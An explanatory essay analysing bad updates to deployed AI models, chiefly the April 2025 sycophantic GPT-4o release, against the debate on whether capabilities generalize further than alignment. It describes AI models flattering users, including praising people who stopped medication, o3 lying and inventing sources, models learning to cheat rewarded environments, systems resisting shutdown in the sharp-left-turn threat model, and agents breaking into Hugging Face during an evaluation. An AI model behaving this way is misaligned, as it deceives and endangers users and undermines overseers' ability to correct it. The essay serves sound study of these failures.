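# Do bad updates to deployed AI models show capabilities generalizing further than alignment?

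## Model updates, regressions and the two explanations

A deployed update is a new version of an AI model, or of the product around it, that replaces one already in public use. Developers regularly update large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, by training them further or changing the software around them, and they often keep the old name. Most updates attract little comment, but some introduce a regression, meaning a behaviour that gets worse from one version to the next. For example, the model may start to praise bad ideas, leave code unfinished or overuse certain phrases.

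In the simplest kind of bad update, a model passes its developer's checks, ships, and within days behaves in a way the developer did not want. The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it after three days. Such a failure may show only that the developer rewarded the wrong thing and never tested for it. But some people who worry about advanced AI expect capabilities to generalize further than alignment, meaning that a model's skill at doing things carries over to new situations more dependably than its disposition to do what its developers want. If they are right, a bad update might be an early, small instance of something much worse.

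Many regressions don't help decide between the two explanations, because the developer knew about them before release and the dispute is about regressions that testing misses. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that serves ChatGPT's free users. The release notes promised more concise answers and less flattery, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. OpenAI's safety report, published the same day, showed higher factual error rates than the version from three weeks earlier on all six measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). The length-adjusted score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder variant from 27.2 to 22.8. Whatever caused these regressions, OpenAI found them in testing and released the update anyway.

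### How a developer makes an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the April 2025 episode, describes how it updates its models. An update starts from a pre-trained model, a network that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Pre-training the largest models takes months, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) points out that developers therefore do not repeat it, but fine-tune regularly and cheaply. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant.

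Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets a rating. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

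The rating combines several scores, each called a reward signal. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. In the simplest arrangement the total is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

where each $r_i$ is one signal's score for a response and each $w_i$ is the weight the developer gives that signal.

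The weights matter as much as the signals do. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and two possible answers receive these invented scores. A frank answer scores 0.8 on a quality signal and 0.4 on a signal that predicts user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With 90% of the weight on quality, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.54. With the weight split evenly, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, as it does whenever user approval carries more than 37.5% of the weight. Both signals are reasonable, and a developer could inspect each one separately without finding anything wrong.

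This can also happen because OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to training independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. Changes that each looked good alone can together produce a model nobody intended.

### How a developer checks it

As of May 2025, OpenAI put a candidate model through four kinds of check. Offline evaluations tested the model on prepared datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced employees talked to the model and judged how it felt. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and the company compared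 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

If training has already rewarded the model for pleasing users, then user approval in an A/B test of this kind is close to what training increased. A good result confirms that training made the model more pleasing to users, but is poor evidence that this was a good change to make.

How much the whole battery can catch depends on evaluation coverage, meaning the range of behaviours and situations the developer's tests sample and how densely they sample them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small study done by hand, compared versions of Anthropic's Claude models on programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable, but results drifted on tasks that asked for structured data. One model wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in objects nobody had requested.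 The study is too small to show how common such drift is, but it shows a kind of change that an average correctness score misses. A model's tone or willingness to disagree can drift just as easily.

### The two readings

On the misspecification reading, training works as usual, and a regression happens because the developer rewarded the wrong behaviour and didn't test for it. Someone with access to the reward signals can test this claim directly by comparing the scores of responses with and without the behaviour.

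On the mechanism-change reading, a regression shows that the model is computing its behaviour in a new way that existing evaluations cannot detect. This combines two different claims, which arguments about bad updates often conflate.

The weak form is only that the model's internal processing changed. This is surely true, because training changes the weights, but it would be equally true of an update that fixed a fault and harmed nothing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding by Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning alters how strongly a model uses its existing internal features, rather than creating new ones. This describes what fine-tuning does, but it gives no reason to think that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

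In the strong form, a gain in capability displaced a disposition from earlier training, while the model's behaviour on tests stayed the same. Only this form supports the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and all its parts must hold. Without a gain in capability, alignment had nothing to lag behind. If behaviour on the tests did change, the developer had a warning and chose to ship the update anyway, which is a failure of judgement.

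Goal misgeneralization is the closest thing in the research literature to the strong form. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent in a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was reliably at the end of the level during training. The agent learned to head for the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still played skilfully but ignored the coin.

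*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines the idea so that it also applies outside reinforcement learning. Let a function $s$ score how well behaviour serves the intended goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a test setting when the model has the capabilities needed to achieve $s$, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. A model that cannot do the task has a capability failure, not goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was for the coin. The strong form adds the claim that the older version had the right disposition and the newer, more capable one lost it.

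Outside a toy game, it is hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions such as how to commit crimes. The reward may have favoured such answers, or it may never have covered them and the model generalized "be helpful" further than anyone intended. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues (2022) report a conjecture that favours the second explanation, but they call it speculative.

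Under both explanations, the developer's existing tests missed the regression. They differ on what a new test aimed directly at the behaviour would show. If misspecification fully explains the regression, an ordinary test of this kind should find it. On the strong form, the test may well find nothing, and the behaviour may appear only off-distribution, on inputs unlike those used in training or testing. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, likewise warns that goal misgeneralization may escape notice in training and testing and cause harm only after deployment.

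Kaplan's own experiment shows how easily one can mistake the first situation for the second. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With that reasoning on, its answers did not measurably differ from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, although readings of its internal state had moved steadily. That looks very like a hidden change of mechanism. But when Kaplan switched the reasoning off and asked again, the answers shifted in step with the harmful share. A purely behavioural test could find the drift after all, provided that someone ran it in the right setting. (Nor does the case fit the strong form in other respects: Kaplan put the harmful advice into the training data on purpose, and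 no gain in capability drove the change.)

### Explanations outside training

Sometimes a model seems to get worse even though its weights have not changed, because the developer has changed the product layer around it: the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation), default settings, memory or caching. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a caching bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of its messages. Anthropic found that its API, through which programmers reach the models directly, was unaffected. A theory about how training had changed the model would therefore not have explained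 the complaints.

One episode can involve both layers. The April 2025 update brought new weights and a new system prompt, as noted in Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who blamed unintended effects of the system message.

It is also possible that the models did not get worse and users just began to notice existing flaws. When people complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was declining, Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, hypothesized that people notice more issues the more they use the model, according to the German broadcaster DW. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off.

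Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* led with this result. But all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor ran the same versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version actually checked for divisors. Accuracy fell because the default guess had changed, not because GPT-4 had lost an ability to identify primes.

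That is a good reason to be suspicious of any claim that an update raised or lowered "capability" if it rests on one lopsided test. It does not quite vindicate Welinder, though, because behaviour had changed, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a change in behaviour can disrupt a user's working methods as thoroughly as a loss of ability would.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the results we should expect if each explanation were complete on its own. It has no column for the weak form of the mechanism-change reading, because that form is compatible with any result that follows a change in the weights.

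| | Misspecification | Mechanism change (strong form) | Product layer | Users noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did capability rise? | Not necessarily | Yes | No; performance may fall | No |
| Did the reward pay for the behaviour? | Yes | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Does a targeted test detect it? | Yes | No, or only off-distribution | Yes, on the shipped product | Yes, equally in old and new versions |
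| Does it spread beyond what was rewarded? | Little | Yes | It follows the faulty setting | No new spread |
| Does it go when the reward is removed? | Yes | No, or only partly | No; fixing the product does it | No |

Some of these rows distinguish between the two explanations better than others. Most major updates raise capability, for reasons that may be unrelated to the regression, so a "yes" in the first row is weak evidence unless someone can link the capability gain to the regression.

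The last row requires component removal, in which the developer retrains the model, or trains it further, without one suspected reward signal, keeping everything else the same. A rollback, which restores an earlier version of the whole model, undoes every change and so cannot isolate the reward's effect. Outsiders can seldom fill in this row or the one about what the reward reinforced. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, relays the complaint that people outside the companies can only reason backwards from results.

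OpenAI published unusually full information about one harmless regression. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced this increase to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Across the datasets the company audited, the signal tended to score outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them, doing so in 76.2% of cases. The reward therefore favoured the behaviour, and a simple word count can detect it, as the misspecification explanation predicts.

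The fourth row is less clear-cut. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of creatures without that prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion during training. The company also found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and says that a model's own outputs can carry a rewarded tic into later training. A tic can therefore spread without any gain in capability displacing a good disposition. The same loop makes the last row harder to interpret, because a habit that has entered the training data can persist after the reward that started it is gone.

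The goblins also show that both readings can be true of the same case. A badly chosen reward produced the habit, which then generalized in a way nobody had asked for. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the general point that a developer can specify a goal imperfectly and the model can then also generalize badly from it. A 2026 forum post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, combines the two readings for GPT-4o. It attributes the flattery to training on thumbs-up ratings, which is misspecification, and also to OpenAI's shaping surface behaviour while neglecting the model's underlying motives, which is closer to the mechanism-change reading. (Its author later told readers to discount most of the post.) Evidence of misspecification in such cases is not evidence of bad generalization, which is the part that bears on whether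 capabilities generalize further than alignment.

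## The theoretical case for and against capabilities generalizing further than alignment

The argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment was originally about a hypothetical future system far more capable than any chatbot of the time. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Whether a flattering chatbot is evidence for the claim depends on the argument's assumptions.

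### Why skill might carry over when good aims do not

Soares expects that some developer will eventually train a system that works well far outside its training data and can master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained on its most impressive feats. He calls this transition a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will fail at the same time as its capabilities rapidly improve.

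Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and making plans that work. These lessons share a simple logical structure, so a system that has learned some of them tends to learn the rest, which he compares to sliding into a well. But good thinking can serve almost any goal, and he sees no comparable well that would pull a system's goal towards the one its developers intended.

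Developers train some good behaviour into a system, such as letting operators shut it down. Soares regards such training as a patch, and thinks greater skill works against it, because a system can pursue nearly any goal better if it stays switched on. He expects the trained behaviour to fail once a system is capable enough to recognise this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, gives the underlying reason in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022): "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions" (quoted in Steven Byrnes's review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, 2025). Training counts the failed prediction as an error and corrects for it, but a goal that fits every training case and goes wrong elsewhere produces no such error.

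That argument is a little too quick, because a false belief that never causes an error in training isn't corrected either. The difference appears later, when the system is in use. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay from the company Goodfire AI, describes a hypothetical model that can calculate logarithms but has also learned, from a quirk in its data, to expect answers beginning with 2. Eventually this habit spoils a program or a bridge simulation, and a capable model trying to get the program working will find the mistake. Now suppose training has also left the model with a desire to make people dependent on it. The model may notice the desire, but no failed calculation will show that it is a mistake, so whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values.

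Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes, and did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire rather than an explicit wish to reproduce. Their descendants can now reason about genetic fitness, but few of them have adopted it as a goal. They use their ability to reason to build rockets and invent condoms.

Soares says that the leap in capability will reveal that the system's alignment was shallow. The earlier, weaker system may never have had the right aims, and may only have behaved as if it did wherever anyone looked. "Generalize" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since it suggests that training gave the system good values that then failed in new situations.

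Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, break the scenario into three claims. Capabilities will generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and people will be unable to stop the transition or correct the system in time. They treat two further claims as optional: that capabilities in different domains will generalize at once, and that the change will be abrupt. (A network can change abruptly in training without losing any good disposition, so abruptness alone would prove little.)

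### Why alignment might generalize at least as well

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge disputes the usual claim that capabilities generalize further. He starts from a passing conjecture, in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. The reward model predicts how people would rate a response, and the policy is the model that writes the responses. If judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, alignment may generalize further than capabilities.

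Developers often build the reward model as a small addition to a much larger network, and Millidge takes its success as a sign that judging an output is easier than producing one. Checking a proof is also easier than finding one. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and usually do fine, but no similarly simple rule helps a system that is unsure how to achieve something. People also write about their values constantly, so a model trained on their writing learns a great deal about those values with almost no extra training. Even young children know what they want in unfamiliar situations long before they can reliably get it.

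These are decent reasons to expect a capable model to understand human values, but much weaker reasons to expect it to act on them. Soares had already written that a language model's success at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in a system that acts partly on learned habit rather than explicit planning. He also warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model, with nothing to restrain it, can find the reward model's flaws, especially when the policy is the more powerful network. A sycophantic update could easily come from careless optimization of this kind, so it doesn't refute him.

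Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, instead disputes the analogy with human evolution. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and only genetic changes accumulated. Pope argues that human capabilities leapt because culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates. Even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, culture would still advance roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't throw away billions of steps of learning for every step they keep, so Pope expects no similar leap.

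He also denies that humans are an example of a trained system entering a new environment. People learn throughout their lives, so someone who grows up with condoms and ice cream is like a new training run in different conditions. On this account, the gap between human desires and genetic fitness is little evidence of how a trained model will behave after release.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that explaining a historical case doesn't make it worthless as evidence, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. That seems right, but it supports only a weak form of the analogy. If the human leap depended on a bottleneck that AI training lacks, it can still show that such leaps are possible, but it doesn't make one likely in AI.

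Pope's more useful argument concerns ordinary progress in AI. He lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven capability advances, such as better scaling of training and more efficient arithmetic. He expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings. This is a forecast, which Pope suggests testing by picking a pair at random and measuring whether the capability advance makes the alignment technique less effective. His main exception is techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, which a new architecture could break. A pessimist can accept this and still worry, since most of the eleven advances are modest and Soares was writing about a large one.

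Pope also says that the choice of architecture is "values neutral", unlike the choice of training data. Routine updates consist largely of new data and new rewards, so on his view they could easily change a model's behavior even when its abilities hardly change.

### Autonomy and supervision

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how the AI will work. Human scientists generate ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and build on them indefinitely. A system that did all of this by itself would keep discovering options its developers had never considered, and so would move further and further from the conditions it was trained in. Experiments and consistency checks would correct its beliefs in any field, but they would not keep its goals as its developers had set them.

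According to Byrnes, the optimists usually imagine people staying involved, so that human preferences can guide an AI even when its skills far exceed those of humans. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one, and an AI could learn that preference from him before anyone learned how to make one. If the AI encountered something truly new, it could stop and ask.

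Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects developers to build systems that run the whole process without people. When he wrote, he thought publicly available models did not do this to any significant degree. They could build on their own conclusions within a conversation, but lasting improvement came from people supplying new data and training. He told a commenter that observing these models could not settle the dispute because the transition to such systems had not yet happened. The commenter replied that a sharp turn without warning would be surprising if progress is continuous.

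Systems have become more autonomous since then, so Byrnes's description may no longer hold for the most advanced of them. But routine chatbot updates are still fairly closely supervised. Employees choose the data and the rewards, users complain, and the company can withdraw the update. People can therefore correct the model's aims roughly as failed predictions correct its beliefs, though they do so late and only for faults they notice.

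### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The dispute over a sharp left turn is speculative, but researchers have produced goal misgeneralization on a small scale, as with the video-game agent that ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, where the designer's specification is itself flawed.

Sycophancy could arise in either way. If raters prefer flattery, the developer has misspecified the reward. But imagine scrupulous raters who give 1 to every true answer and 0 to every false one, in training conversations where the user is right with probability $p$. A model that always tells the truth and one that always agrees with the user then earn average rewards of

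$$R_{\text{truth}} = 1, \qquad R_{\text{agree}} = p.$$

At $p = 0.99$ the difference is only 0.01, and at $p = 1$ it is zero. Training might then produce a model that agrees with everyone, even though no rater rewarded a false answer. The fault would appear once people who are often wrong used the model.

Transcripts of the two models might look identical, but the developer could use the training records to tell them apart. The remedies also differ. Removing an approval signal could help with flattery that raters rewarded, but scrupulous raters gave no bad signal to remove, so the developer would have to add conversations in which the user is mistaken.

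A gain in capability can also make an existing fault worse without changing the model's goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a system that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of what earns reward. A better world model makes the system more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is systematically biased, it also makes the system better at pursuing the wrong thing. Suppose a chatbot has always sought approval and an update makes it better at guessing what each user wants to hear. Its flattery would get worse as its skill improved, even though it had lost no good disposition.

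The Goodfire essay makes misspecification harder to distinguish from misgeneralization. It argues that trainers often fail to recognize aligned behaviour even in the cases they grade, partly because an aligned model wouldn't always tell graders what they most wanted to hear. Training would then favour other behaviour from the start. If so, misspecification is close to normal in training, and finding that it caused a bad update is less reassuring than it sounds.

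### What the argument predicts for a routine update

Soares claims that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize real well". A routine update that changes a chatbot's tone and makes it slightly more capable doesn't meet that condition, so his claim doesn't imply that the new version will or won't flatter people.

The April 2025 GPT-4o update also fits Krakovna and colleagues' scenario poorly. Nobody reported a leap in ability across many domains, and OpenAI was able to intervene within days. The update resembles the scenario mostly in that the model's behaviour got worse.

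Soares expects models to improve on measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. But if good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence about what follows, ordinary bad behaviour before it should be weak evidence too. He concedes that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late, since people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he can't say precisely which ones.

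Bayes' rule shows how far a single update should move anyone. If $H$ is the claim and $E$ is the observed episode, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

Take someone who starts with 30% confidence in the claim and sees a company release a sycophantic model after rewarding user approval. Both sides expect this sort of thing, so give it a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Confidence rises from 30% to about 33%. (These numbers, and those that follow, are only illustrations.)

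Evidence for the strong form of the mechanism-change reading, in which a capability gain displaces a good disposition without changing behaviour on tests, would be much more informative. Suppose the chance of finding such evidence in a given update is 20% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. Finding it would then raise confidence in the claim from 30% to about 81%, while looking carefully and finding nothing would lower confidence only to about 26%. Someone who expects no such evidence until the sharp left turn would put the 20% and 2% much closer together and learn less from either result.

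The Goodfire essay's argument applies to current models, because the essay claims that capable systems correct their own mistakes all the time, well before any dramatic transition. If so, as models improve, they should fix more of their own coding errors in unfamiliar settings, while their sycophancy should fall only where developers work on it. One sycophantic update can't test this prediction. We would need to measure skill and honesty on unfamiliar inputs across a series of versions, with comparable effort put into training both.

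### How people have interpreted the episodes

Nobody appears to have published the strong form as an explanation of these updates. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They discuss the GPT-4o episode and people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and conclude that "you don't get what you train for". They think training produces brittle substitutes for the intended goal, but that the model's capabilities need not be brittle. They do not claim that the April update replaced one internal mechanism with another.

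Their main evidence is a gap between what models say and what they do. ChatGPT readily agrees that it shouldn't encourage psychosis and can explain how to avoid doing so, yet in some conversations it told vulnerable users that they were brilliant and had discovered something important. Allan Brooks, one such user, escaped his delusion partly by asking another company's chatbot, which quickly recognized that ChatGPT's claims were baseless. New York Times journalists tested the second chatbot and found that it could behave as ChatGPT had.

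This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks alignment mostly requires understanding values. The second chatbot judged well when it came to the conversation fresh, but it still behaved badly elsewhere. However, rewarding a model for pleasing users and testing it mostly on short conversations could produce the same gap between judgment and behaviour. The cases are also anecdotes, drawn from an enormous number of users. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the models' behaviour would be bad even if every person harmed had already been vulnerable, which is fair, but it doesn't tell us what caused the behaviour.

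Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that sycophancy persisted for months after OpenAI tried to stop it. Their notes quote OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement, which reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in targeted tests. So an ordinary test could detect the behaviour and further training could reduce it, as the misspecification reading predicts. They wouldn't regard this as a refutation, because they expect companies to suppress visible symptoms one at a time while the underlying problem remains. That may be true, but then neither the persistence of sycophancy nor its decline can do much to test their view.

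In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith replies to the book's wider argument. He grants that current models may run on a tangle of strange drives. If that tangle already generalizes reasonably well, he thinks a similar one might do so in a more powerful system. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but that alone doesn't show that they are too unreliable to use. His argument weakens the inference from weird behaviour in current models to catastrophe from more capable ones, though it relies on success with current systems carrying over, which Soares doubts.

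Forum writers more often blame OpenAI's choices. The 2026 post that blamed thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o's flattery treats the flattery as one of several OpenAI failures. Another is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents, but that happened during an evaluation, so it wasn't a regression in a deployed update. One reader suggested that people notice more of OpenAI's failures because it has had more users and press attention than its rivals. The reader thought Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was more sycophantic than any deployed version of GPT-4o, but far fewer people used it. Nobody in the exchange measured this, but it is a good reason not to infer how often such failures occur from how often they make the news.

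Mowshowitz, in his post-mortem of the GPT-4o episode, also discusses o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with a reputation for lying and making up sources. He thinks a model rewarded for cheating in some training environments will learn to cheat in general, and that the problem grows with capability because a smarter model finds more ways to cheat. A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. If a model can find a rewarded cheat in each of $n$ environments with independent probability $q$, the chance that it finds at least one is

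$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With 100 environments, increasing $q$ from 1% to 3% raises that chance from 63% to 95%. Capability would then outpace alignment through misspecification alone, because training actually rewarded cheating.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post joked that the "propensity to hack" seems to generalize further than capabilities do. The commenter saw a possible upside, because a model that cheats wherever it can may stop learning the skills its developers hoped to teach it. With respect to skill, this possibility is nearly the opposite of Soares's forecast, in which the system loses its alignment but remains extremely competent.

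## Case report: the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and over the following year OpenAI released five major updates to it that focused on personality and helpfulness. The company expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle. Outsiders know more about this update than about almost any other bad one, including what OpenAI's own checks showed before release, because of two posts by the company and later newspaper reporting.

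### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). In its release notes, OpenAI claimed that the model was better at solving scientific and technical problems and saved information to memory at better times. It also mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive.

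Staff spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Fortune reported that Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully be complete for paying users later that day.

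By then users had posted many examples on social media. The programmer Willison (2025) highlighted one from a Reddit user who had proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. The model called the idea genius and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into it. Another user said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and the model replied "I am so proud of you", according to CNN (2025). OpenAI declined to comment on that case to the BBC (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). When a third user, who had also stopped medication, reported hearing radio signals through the walls, the model praised them for speaking their truth "so clearly and powerfully", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an outside review of the episode.

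In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Screenshots are a poor guide to how often this happened, because people share the most absurd replies and, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, users soon began baiting the model into ridiculous answers. OpenAI gave no rate in either post. But the model also flattered users who weren't trying to provoke it. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for feedback on an outline and being told that her material was "absolutely pivotal" and her instincts were great.

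### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said in a short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller second post, it explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

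OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made matters worse, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Memory added to the sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

It is easy to see how changes that look fine individually could do this. Suppose that the old training scored a frank answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduced this lead by 0.12. (The numbers are invented.) After $k$ changes the frank answer's lead is

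$$m(k) = 0.30 - 0.12k.$$

The frank answer leads by 0.18 with one change and by 0.06 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06 and training starts to favour it. An engineer who tested each change separately would find the frank answer still ahead, and would notice the danger only by measuring how far its lead had shrunk.

The same example shows why it is hard to identify a single cause. Removing any one of the three changes would put the frank answer back in the lead, so someone who removed only one would conclude that it was the cause. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight combinations of changes and measure the flattery in each. It has published no ablation (an experiment that removes components to measure their effects) for this update. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and gave it four days after the rollback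 began, which left little time for a series of training runs.

The two posts also differ on how new the thumbs ratings were. In the first, OpenAI mentions them as a normal part of teaching its models how to behave, but in the second it describes them as an additional reward signal introduced in this update. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years, seemed not to have used them this way before.

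Later reporting makes the second version a bit easier to understand. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on user preferences, gathered by showing people two answers side by side millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". So users' approval had shaped the model long before April, and the thumbs ratings may have added more of much the same signal. We don't know how much weight either signal carried.

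The explanation that the system message caused the sycophancy, which the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin offered with the Sunday-night fix, has not held up well. Willison published a comparison of leaked prompts, in which the old one had an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" and the new one had an instruction to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. He later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause. Other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

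OpenAI says its fix, a few sentences of instruction, mitigated much of the damage. If so, the updated model could still be fairly frank when told to be, which suggests that the update changed its default behavior more than its abilities. This evidence is weak because OpenAI published no measurements from before and after the fix.

### What the checks found

Most of what outsiders know about the decision to release the update comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

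Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some of ChatGPT's users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, later called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

Choosing a winner this way can favour flattery even if no reward signal does. If five candidates' tendencies to flatter varied along a bell curve and users always chose the most flattering one, the winner would on average be 1.16 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. Real users also care about other things, so the effect would be smaller. Still, besides missing the problem, the A/B test may have helped to select the model that had it.

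The offline evaluations did not reveal the problem either. OpenAI says that they generally looked good, particularly those that tested behaviour. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, estimates that the company's checks produced hundreds of signals, many of which suggested the new model was better. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, although its published rules of behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly prohibited it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

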